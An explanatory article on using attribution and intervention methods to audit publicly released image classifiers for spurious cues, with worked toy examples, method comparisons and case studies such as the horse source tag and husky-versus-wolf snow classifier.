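# Using explanation methods to find spurious and fragile behaviour in publicly released neural networks

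## What it means to audit a released network

A released network is a trained neural network whose weights other people can download or extract and run themselves. An audit is an examination of such a network by people who did not train it. Many released networks are classifiers, which assign an input, for example a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse" or "car", or "benign" or "malignant". A classifier can give the right answer for a bad reason. For instance, it may recognise horse pictures by a watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures in its training data. Explanation methods estimate what a network's prediction depended on, so outsiders can use them to look for such reasons.

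The weights are the numbers, usually many millions, that determine how a network turns pixels into an answer. During training, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time, so that the answers come closer to the labels. The finished network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. A standard formula converts logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 4 for "horse", 1 for "car" and 0 for "dog" become probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. To test the predictions, developers keep some labelled examples out of training. The share of those examples that the network gets right is its test accuracy.

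Much of the research on image classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people labelled by content. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used a subset of 1,000 classes, and an "ImageNet classifier" is usually a network trained to recognise those classes.

Training a network from scratch takes a lot of labelled data and computing, so people often fine-tune somebody else's network, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset of their own. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public collection of models, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million models in 2025. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family trees that fine-tuning and other adaptations produce on the site. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants across five generations. A descendant can inherit its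 ancestor's flaws, so a fault in one popular network may turn up in many others.

The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot was Falconsai's *nsfw image detection*, which classifies images as "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work, meaning explicit). It is a fairly typical case. Falconsai took a network trained on a large version of ImageNet, fine-tuned it on about 80,000 images and put the weights online with a few lines of sample code. The model's page has shown about 6.2 million downloads in a single month. The 80,000 images are proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect them.

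### What an outsider can see

How far an audit can go depends on the auditor's access to the network. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels. An auditor with black-box access can only send in inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate values a network computes), the gradients and the ability to fine-tune the network. A gradient measures how fast a logit changes with a small change to, for example, a single pixel, and many explanation methods are built on it. Casper and colleagues use the term outside-the-box access for information about how a network was developed and where it runs, such as training data, code, documentation and deployment details.

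Anyone who downloads a released network can inspect its weights, activations and gradients, but its training data and documentation are often harder to get. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), even auditors with white-box access typically do not get the training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of some 1.9 million models on Hugging Face list their training datasets in their metadata. About a third have no model card, the document meant to describe a model's purpose and limits. Disclosure is more common among popular models, but it is declining. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

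An outsider usually receives the final weights without a record of the training run, and seldom learns which earlier versions the developers tried or why they chose this one. Without the training images, an auditor cannot count how many horse pictures carry a watermark, and has to find any such pattern by studying the network's behaviour on whatever test images they can collect. ImageNet classifiers are an exception, because researchers can check a suspicion against the training photographs. That is a good reason to practise on them, though it also makes the task easier than auditing the Falconsai filter.

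### Clever Hans and spurious cues

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin named Hans seemed able to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him in a long series of controlled trials. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that 98% of the horse's answers to number cards were right when the questioner knew the number, and 8% were right when nobody present did. With large blinders on, Hans scored 89% when the questioner stood in view and 6% otherwise. Hans was watching the questioners' heads, which leaned forward slightly as they watched the hoof. When the taps reached the right number, the questioners jerked their heads up a little without knowing it, and Hans stopped.

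A network shows Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse, when it gives right answers by relying on a spurious cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to image classifiers, including one that recognised some horse photos by a source tag in the corner.

A spurious cue is an input feature that occurs with a class in the training data but does not make something a member of that class. For example, photos usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so grass predicts "cow" fairly well, even though a cow indoors is still a cow. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues use the word slightly more narrowly. They call a feature that merely accompanies the class "correlated", and call it "spurious" only once the classifier has learned it.

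A spurious cue is harmful when it makes a network predict a class whose object is not in the image. Photographs of hummingbirds often include red feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and ImageNet classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird".

Whether a cue does this kind of harm depends on how much it adds to the logit. Suppose two networks are given an image of a car with a tag in the corner. In both, the car's shape gives "car" a logit of 3, while "horse" has a logit of 0 without the tag. If the tag adds 1 to the horse logit in the first network and 4 in the second, only the second network changes its label to "horse". An auditor who checked only whether the networks respond to the tag would treat them alike.

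A prediction is fragile if a change irrelevant to the task overturns it, or if it survives the removal of the meaningful content. For example, the label "cow" is fragile if it switches to "camel" when the same cow appears against a yellow background, or if it stays "cow" when the cow is painted out and only the meadow remains.

These definitions lean on phrases like "irrelevant to the task", and no measurement of the network can settle what those mean. In statistics a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. Machine-learning researchers rarely work with that definition, as Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found when they coded 287 papers on the subject. Only 12 relied on causality. In 126 papers the complaint was that a cue fails to carry over to new data, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does social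 or ethical harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. (One paper could count under several headings.)

The grounds for calling a cue spurious can conflict. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so neither causes the other, but a model that predicted one from the other might do fairly well and go on doing so. The purpose of the network matters too. One ImageNet photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish with its own class, shows an angler posing with the catch. For picking one label from the list of 1,000, only the fish should count, since the list has no entry for "angler". For sorting holiday pictures, the angler may matter most. An auditor therefore has to say what the network is for before calling a cue spurious, and two auditors with different purposes could read the same evidence differently. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder",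 which goes a bit far for the feeder without a bird, where the label is plainly false. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that people use context too, and a classifier that becomes slightly more confident about a cow because of the grass is not obviously faulty.

### Why test accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually take their test and training examples from the same collection, so a cue introduced by accident when the data was collected ends up in both sets.

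In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 photos, 100 show horses. Twenty of the horse photos carry a source tag, and no other photos do. The training data has the same proportions. Three networks classify the test photos. The first recognises horses by shape and finds 90% of them, with or without a tag. The second answers "horse" if it detects either the shape or the tag. The third uses only the tag. For simplicity, none of them mistakes an untagged photo of something else for a horse. The networks then classify 1,000 new photos. Because these come from a different website, none of the 100 horse photos has a tag, but 50 of the other photos do.

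| Cue that the network relies on | Horses found in the test | Test accuracy | Accuracy on the new photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 90 of 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Shape or tag | 92 of 100 | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Tag only | 20 of 100 | 92.0% | 85.0% |

Even the pure tag reader gets 92%, mostly because nine photos in ten contain no horse. A developer who looked at the horse class separately would catch this. The network in the middle row is more worrying, because anyone choosing by test accuracy would choose it. It has the best test score of the three, on horses and overall, because the tag lets it identify two horses whose shape it missed. A larger test set from the same source would not help, since the tags would appear in the same proportion.

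Delzer and Bender (2026) describe the same problem in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They write that validation data, the examples developers use to choose between versions of a network, often contains the same spurious correlations, so performance looks high throughout development and can drop sharply in a new environment. Neuhaus and colleagues make a related point about harmful cues. A classifier that also labels empty feeders "hummingbird" need not lose accuracy on a test set, and it cannot lose any if the test set has no empty feeders.

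Falconsai reports an accuracy of 98.04%. The running time and speed published with that figure imply 16,000 evaluation images, exactly a fifth of 80,000, which suggests that the developers set aside part of their own collection for testing. If so, the score is good evidence of how the filter handles pictures gathered in the same way, but not of how it handles others.

### From a highlighted cue to an error

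Auditors who want to know more than a network's test score often begin with an attribution map, usually drawn as a heatmap, which rates how much each part of one input contributed to one output. Suppose the map for a horse photo highlights the source tag. An auditor might then make three claims, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the map highlights the tag. This describes only the explanation method's output, and the method could be wrong. A stronger claim is that the network uses the tag, so its output would be different without it. The strongest is that the tag causes errors when people use the network in practice.

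To go further than the map, the auditor can run an intervention test, which changes the input and measures how the prediction changes. The three basic interventions are removing the suspected cue, adding it to an input where it does not belong, and showing it alone. Pfungst did all three with the horse. The blinders removed the cue. In another test, Pfungst asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but held still until the fourteenth tap and only then looked up, and Hans answered 14. And when Pfungst bent down to write in a notebook without having asked a question, Hans began to tap.

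A test that removes a cue needs a control, because the method of removal may itself affect the result. Blinders might upset a horse, so a poor score with blinders on would prove little by itself. Pfungst left them on throughout and moved the questioner in and out of view. Similarly, a network may react to the grey square an auditor uses to cover a tag, so the auditor also covers a patch of empty background with an identical square. If the horse logit falls from 7 to 3 when the square hides the tag, but only to 6.9 when it hides some sky, then the network was using the tag.

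Removal of a cue can also be incomplete. Wilhelm von Osten, the horse's owner, at first supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them among the trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it appear that Hans was right more than half the time without seeing anyone. Similarly, if careless editing leaves a faint trace of a watermark, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the network does not rely on it.

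An edited photo is not enough to show that the cue causes errors in use. An auditor also needs to estimate how often the cue appears without the class and how often it then changes the answer. The product of the two is the share of inputs that the cue spoils. In the example above, 5% of the new photos had a tag and no horse, the tag decided the answer for all of them, and the middle network lost five percentage points as a result. If only one photo in a thousand had carried a stray tag, the same network would have lost a tenth of a point this way. A missing cue can also cause errors, and the network lost another 0.2 points on two horses that it had recognised only when they came with a tag. Unedited photographs, like those of the empty feeders, are better evidence than pasted ones because they show that the error can happen on a picture somebody might really upload. They still do not show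 how often it happens, which depends on where the network runs, and an outside auditor often has no information about that.

An auditor can run all of these tests without looking inside the network, by editing a photo and comparing the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that such black-box results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues object that such an audit is only as good as the inputs the auditor thinks of trying. The objection is strong here, because an auditor has to suspect the tag before cutting it out, and a single photograph contains far more patches, colours and textures than a person could edit one at a time. An attribution map narrows the candidates to a few that the auditor can edit first.

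## How explanation methods assign credit to parts of an input

The meaning of the scores in an attribution map depends on the method. In some methods, the score for a part of the input is the effect of changing or deleting that part, and in others it is the part's share of the logit. A toy classifier with two inputs can show the differences and is small enough to work through by hand.

Let *object* be 1 if a photo shows a horse and 0 if it does not, and let *watermark* be 1 if the photo carries a watermark. The logit for "horse" is

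f = max(0, 2·object + 3·watermark − 1)

The −1 is a bias, a constant that the network adds for every input. The max(0, …) step, called a ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Real networks contain many thousands of units of roughly this form. A watermarked photo of a horse gets a logit of 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. A horse without a watermark gets 1, a watermark without a horse gets 2, and a photo with neither gets 0. An auditor would want to know that this classifier depends more on the watermark than on the horse.

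### Gradients and occlusion

The plain gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the slope of the logit with respect to one input while the others stay fixed. For the watermarked horse, the slopes are 2 for the object and 3 for the watermark. In a real network, one backward pass gives the slope for every pixel at once. A backward pass calculates from the logit back to the pixels, using the same method as training.

A slope measures how a small change in an input would affect the output, which can differ from how much that input contributed to the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A watermark detector already at its maximum output would behave the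 same way, so the clearest watermarks could get the smallest gradients. A large slope can also mislead, for instance when the network uses an input only to subtract noise from another input (a suppressor variable).

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. If f were a plain weighted sum, this product would be exactly what each term adds to the output. Here the products are 2 and 3, which sum to 5 rather than the output of 4 because the method assigns no credit to the bias.

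Occlusion needs no calculus, because the auditor only replaces one part of the input with a neutral value and records how far the logit drops. Removing the watermark takes f from 4 to 1, a drop of 3, and removing the object takes it from 4 to 2, a drop of 2. On a real photo, the auditor slides a grey or black square across the image and runs the network once for each position. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels fits 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a coarse map takes 196 runs, while covering one pixel at a time would take more than 50,000.

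Occlusion is a simple intervention test, but covering one part at a time can miss a cue that appears twice. Suppose a photo has a watermark in the left corner and another in the right, and either is enough to bring the model's output f to 1, so f = min(1, left + right), where each term is 1 if that watermark is visible and 0 if it is covered. Covering only one watermark leaves f at 1, so each gets a score of zero, although covering both would reduce f to 0.

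Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by adding the parts one by one in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. Each of the two watermarks then gets 0.5. In the horse example, the watermark adds 3 if it comes after the object and 2 if it comes first, so it gets 2.5 and the object gets 1.5, for a total of 4. But an exact calculation for 20 parts needs the network's output on more than a million combinations, so programs such as KernelSHAP estimate the values from a sample of them.

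### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a different way round flat stretches, called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline x′, an input that should contain no signal, such as a black image. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, so that the photo gradually brightens out of the black, and averages the gradient along the way. Finally it multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

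IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the baseline has both inputs at 0. A fraction α of the way along the path, both inputs equal α and f = max(0, 5α − 1). For the first fifth of the path, f and its slopes are zero. For the remaining four fifths, the slope is 2 for the object and 3 for the watermark, so the object gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the watermark gets 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

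These sum to 4, which is f at the input minus f at the baseline. The same holds for any network made of the usual components, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in f. This property is called completeness, and auditors can use it to check the arithmetic. Programs replace the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. If we use only four points in the example (α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), they all lie beyond the flat stretch, and the scores come out as 2 and 3. These sum to 5 instead of 4, so the auditor needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value. Using this method, they noticed that a network for sorting questions by type was treating the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

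Completeness fixes the total credit, but how it is divided among the inputs depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the same horse photo with the watermark painted out. Only the watermark changes along the path, so it gets 3 and the object gets 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows the same dependence with f = x₁·x₂ and both inputs at 1. A baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a half, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives everything to x₂. Both attributions for the photo are valid. The one with a black baseline explains why the photo scores higher than a black image, and the one with the painted-out baseline explains why it scores higher than the same photo without its watermark. An auditor who already suspects the watermark will probably want the second comparison, but an auditor who doesn't yet know which feature to suspect cannot set it up.

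A black baseline also gives no credit to black pixels, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for them. Black lettering or the black marks on a ruler therefore get no credit, however the network uses them. A white baseline likewise gives no credit to a white watermark. Sarpong and Commey discuss alternatives such as a blurred copy of the photo, the average training image (a uniform grey for ImageNet) or an average over many baselines drawn from the training data. An outsider without the training data has to substitute other images. Occlusion involves the same choice, because the square that covers the watermark needs a colour.

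### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Lapuschkin and colleagues write the rule as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, typically the activation of i times the weight between them. The fraction is i's share of everything that went into j, and the outer sum adds up the relevance i receives from all the units it feeds. The shares for each j add up to one. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, which is called the conservation rule, and the pixel scores sum to the logit.

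In the example, the contributions are 2 and 3, so the object gets two fifths of 4, or 1.6, and the watermark gets three fifths, or 2.4. The ReLU passes relevance through unchanged, since it has one input and one output. If the watermark value were the output of a lower unit, and one patch of pixels had contributed 0.75 to that unit and another 0.25, the next step would split the 2.4 into 1.8 and 0.6.

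The agreement with integrated gradients is partly a coincidence, because this calculation ignores the bias. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes two other treatments. One assigns the bias its own share, so the object gets 2, the watermark 3 and the bias −1. The other splits the bias's share equally between the inputs, so the object gets 1.5 and the watermark 2.5. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and a heatmap is hard to interpret without knowing which rules produced it.

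The rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 5 and −4.9, dividing each by the total of 0.1 gives shares of 50 and −49. The ε-rule reduces this instability by adding a small number to the denominator. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, which reduces noise in networks with many layers. Other extensions of LRP explain why a network treats two images as similar.

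### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network, for years the standard design for image classifiers, slides small filters over the image. Each filter's responses form a grid called a feature map. By the last convolutional layer, the grid is often only 7 by 7 cells, so for a 224-pixel photo each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. There may be hundreds or thousands of feature maps. One might respond to fur and another to lettering.

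Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from this layer. For each feature map Aₖ it averages the gradient of the logit over the Z cells of the grid, which gives the map a weight αₖ. It then adds the feature maps together with those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ (summed over the cells)

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ)

The result is a coarse grid, which the program stretches to the size of the photo. A small watermark shares a grid cell with whatever is around it. The map also leaves out evidence against the class.

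Averaging the gradient can also assign credit to the wrong place. For example, a network with 2 by 2 feature maps might respond to lettering only in the bottom left corner, where source tags usually sit. The gradient for the lettering map is 4 in that cell and 0 in the other three, so its average is 1. If a photo has a tag at the bottom left and an equally strong shop sign at the top right, Grad-CAM highlights both equally, although the sign added nothing to the logit. The variant HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average, so it highlights only the tag. This problem doesn't occur in networks that average each feature map over the grid just before a final linear layer, because the gradient is then the same in every cell.

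### Concept activation vectors

A heatmap shows which parts of an input mattered but not which feature of them the network responded to. A highlighted corner could mean that the network responds to lettering, to the colour of the letters or to a dark strip along the edge. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) counts this among the main limits of heatmaps, because viewers must interpret them and can get it wrong. Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, test for a concept that the auditor names in advance.

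The auditor collects images that contain the concept, say a watermark, and images that do not, then runs them all through the network and records the activations at one layer. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the watermark examples.

The next step measures how the logit changes when the activations move a little in that direction:

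S = ∇f · v

where ∇f is the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's activations. In a layer with two units, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for "horse" is (−1, 2), then S = −0.6 + 1.6 = 1. More "watermark" in the activations means a higher horse logit. The auditor repeats this for many photos of horses and reports the share with a positive S. Comparing that share with the results for directions learned from random sets of images shows whether it could be chance. The share counts only signs, so a feeble effect on every photo scores 100%.

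The vector depends heavily on the example images. If every watermarked example shows a horse and the others show cars, the vector will mostly separate horses from cars. A better design uses the same photos twice, with and without a pasted watermark. Even then, the auditor has to think of watermarks first, so the method is better for checking a suspicion than for finding new problems.

### What the maps give when the watermark is absent

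In the second case, the horse photo has no watermark, so object = 1, watermark = 0 and f = 1. The table gives each method's scores in both cases, with the object first and the watermark second. Integrated gradients and Shapley values use a baseline of zero, and LRP leaves out the bias.

| Method | With watermark (f = 4) | Without watermark (f = 1) | Access needed | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
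| Plain gradient | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | Gradients | One backward pass |
| Gradient times input | 2, 3 | 2, 0 | Gradients | One backward pass |
| Occlusion | 2, 3 | 1, 0 | Outputs | One run per covered patch |
| Shapley values | 1.5, 2.5 | 1, 0 | Outputs | Many runs, usually a sample |
| Integrated gradients | 1.6, 2.4 | 1, 0 | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes |
| LRP | 1.6, 2.4 | 1, 0 | Weights and activations | One modified backward pass |

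When the input has no watermark, every method except the plain gradient assigns the watermark zero credit, even though pasting one in would raise the logit from 1 to 4. The zero is correct for this logit, because an absent watermark contributed nothing to it, but it doesn't mean that the network ignores watermarks.

The plain gradient still gives 3, but it is not reliable either. In a photo with neither a horse nor a watermark, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the function is flat and both slopes are zero. But adding a watermark would raise the horse logit to 2, and this is the sort of photo on which a watermark does harm. In real images, the gradient at a patch of blank sky also describes tiny changes to single pixels, which are very different from adding a whole watermark.

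To find a spurious cue, an auditor has to compute maps for inputs that contain it. In the dataset that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the horse photos carried a source tag, so a random sample of ten horse photos would include at least one tag about 89% of the time. If only one photo in a hundred carried the cue, the auditor would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of including one. Few people will inspect 300 heatmaps for each of 1,000 classes, which is one reason to group similar maps by computer.

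The credit each part of the input receives also depends on which output is explained. Suppose the watermark adds 3 to the logit for "horse" and 3 to the logit for "zebra". A map for the horse logit highlights the watermark, even though the watermark doesn't affect which of the two animals scores higher. A map for the difference between the logits gives the watermark zero credit. Samek and Müller likewise distinguish explaining a prediction by itself from explaining why the network chose one class over another.

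Methods that need only outputs also work on a classifier behind a web service, provided the service returns scores. If it returns only labels, the auditor can't see a drop from 4 to 1 unless it changes the predicted label. Besides occlusion and KernelSHAP, this group includes LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the photo. Grad-CAM and concept activation vectors need both activations and gradients. With a released network the auditor has all of these, so access rarely determines which method to use, and reliability matters more. The methods often disagree much more than they do in the toy example. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

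### Methods for transformers

Many newer image classifiers, including Falconsai's filter, are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the photo into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers, or vector. An attention step replaces each patch's vector with a weighted sum of all the patches' vectors. It computes the weights from the vectors using softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities.

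A transformer's attention weights can be shown directly as a heatmap, but they are the same whichever class the auditor asks about, and they leave out the rest of the network. Gradient times input and integrated gradients run on a transformer without changes, but their maps tend to be noisy.

LRP needs changes to handle attention, because the ordinary rule assumes fixed weights, and here both the weights and the vectors depend on the photo. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights as constants, so all relevance flows back through the vectors. This version is known as CP-LRP. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, gives half the relevance to the vectors and half to the attention weights, then sends the weights' half back through the softmax. Both versions treat the scaling factor in the network's normalisation layers as a constant, because otherwise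 a bias term would absorb nearly all the relevance. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements LRP with a simple program that multiplies the input by a gradient from a single backward pass with modified rules.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by deletion. They removed the parts of an input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's score. A good map gives a large area and a random one gives about zero. On ImageNet photos and a vision transformer called ViT-B-16, they obtained these results:

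| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.27 |

On this image model, switching CP-LRP from the ε-rule to the γ-rule, which reduces noise, raised the score by 3.53. The new attention rule added only 0.13 more. The attention rule made a bigger difference on the language model LLaMA 2, where AttnLRP scored 10.93 at next-word prediction and CP-LRP scored 7.85.

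CP-LRP did better in a later test on text. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) removed one word at a time and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the change in the logit. On single sentences from film reviews, with the language model BERT, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews the two LRP versions scored about the same, at 0.26 and 0.25. These results don't settle which version is better, because removing one word at a time undervalues words that repeat each other, just as covering one of two watermarks undervalues the watermarks. AttnLRP was also slightly ahead in a deletion test on the same short sentences.

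You et al. also proved that AttnLRP can assign credit differently for the same function, depending on how a program computes it. For example, if a program computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the factors get credits of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. This example and an older one from Sundararajan et al. show that LRP is not independent of such details in general, although Sarpong and Commey list it as independent under its standard rules. An auditor could therefore get different maps for two networks that behave identically on every photo.

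Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP also assigned no relevance to the separate information a transformer receives about each patch's position. This could matter if a network relies on a tag that always appears in the same corner. On image transformers of three sizes, their version, PA-LRP, did better than AttnLRP when they removed the least relevant pixels first, but worse in three of six comparisons when they removed the most relevant first. Its maps also matched the outlines of objects slightly better, but this is weak evidence for an auditor. As Samek and Müller note about a similar test, a correct map of a Clever Hans network would fail it because the cue lies outside the object.

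For an image transformer, AttnLRP or CP-LRP with the γ-rule is a reasonable first choice at present. The auditor still has to tune γ and check how the software applies LRP. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations applied it only inside the attention blocks and skipped the layers between them. Occlusion is a useful cross-check because it does not depend on any propagation rule.

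## Case studies of individual predictions

Between 2015 and 2020, researchers found faults in classifiers by working out what the classifiers depended on, often one prediction at a time. The researchers had trained many of these classifiers themselves, so most of the studies did not audit released networks, but the same tests would work on a released network.

### The horse and the source tag

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first described the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues later tested it further. Both studies used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photos with 20 classes, including "horse", "boat" and "car".

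The researchers trained this classifier themselves with a public toolkit. It was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design, rather than a deep network. It describes small patches of a photo by the edges in them, compares the patches with 256 typical ones and summarises the differences as a long list of numbers. It makes one list for the whole photo and others for parts of it, such as the bottom left quarter. A linear formula for each class then turns the lists into a score.

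For comparison, they took a released ImageNet network and fine-tuned it on photos from the 2012 edition of the benchmark. The table shows each classifier's average precision and what the LRP maps highlighted. Average precision measures how well a classifier's scores rank photos that contain the class above photos that don't, with 100% being perfect.

| Class | Fisher-vector classifier | Deep network | Highlighted for the Fisher-vector classifier | Highlighted for the deep network |
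|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Source tag | Horse and rider |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water | Boat |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool and grass | Outline of the sheep |
| All 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% | | |

The two classifiers' scores on horses differ by only about one percentage point, so comparing them did not reveal a problem. But for some horse photos, the explanation attributed nearly all of the Fisher-vector classifier's horse score to the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse photos had such a tag, which researchers had not noticed in years of using the benchmark.

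When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photo, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's prediction hardly changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the Fisher-vector classifier detected a horse only after they added the tag. The version without the tag served as a control, because the meadow alone might have led the classifier to predict a horse.

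Bach and colleagues also averaged the maps over a random sample of photos from each class. The average map for "horse" was strongest in the bottom left corner, so the tag mattered for more than a few odd pictures. The tag cannot have been the only cue, because four fifths of the horse photos had no tag and the classifier still scored 80%. Many of the untagged horse photos came from riding tournaments, and in those the classifier relied on the hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues expected it to miss horses in real-world photos. That is plausible for a horse in a field, with no tag or hurdle, but the tests with edited pictures do not measure how often it would happen.

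The same classifier relied mainly on water to predict "boat". Boats below the horizon lowered the score for that class, because they hid some of the water. When the researchers gave the classifier a photo of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the classifiers learned the tag. The Fisher-vector classifier has separate numbers for each part of the photo, which makes a mark in a fixed corner easy to detect. The deep network had already learned what horses look like from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses. However, the Fisher-vector classifier was trained on photos from the 2007 edition and the deep network on photos from the 2012 edition. If tags were rarer in the 2012 photos, the deep network had less opportunity to learn them.

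Newer designs can also rely on watermarks. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found this in deep anomaly detectors, which learn what normal images look like and flag the rest.

### Dumbbells with arms

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), working at Google, generated images of a chosen class instead of attribution maps. They started from random noise and changed it step by step to raise the class's score in a network that Google had designed. They required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in real photos, because the method did not work well otherwise. The four pictures they published for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

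Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that none of the network's training photos showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They did not report counting those photos or testing the network on photos of dumbbells alone.

Pictures made this way can also exaggerate the importance of a cue, because the procedure adds anything that raises the score. Suppose a dumbbell adds 6 to the logit and an arm adds 0.5. The procedure would still tend to draw the arm, although the network would recognise a dumbbell without it. The arms are therefore a good reason to test the network on photos of dumbbells lying on the floor, but they don't show that it would fail on those photos.

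### Huskies, wolves and newsgroup posts

Another well-known example is a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier by choosing 20 training photos in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. It was a simple linear classifier trained on features from an early layer of Google's released Inception network. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

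"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether people would notice an image classifier's flaw. In the pretest, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions, two of them wrong. They then saw the same photos again with explanations from LIME.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

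No control group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. The example is good evidence that LIME can expose a strong cue to people who know what a spurious correlation is, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a classifier, because this one was trained on 20 hand-picked photos. Later writers sometimes omit that the fault was deliberate. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, list the classifier beside their horse case simply as a model that learned to use snow.

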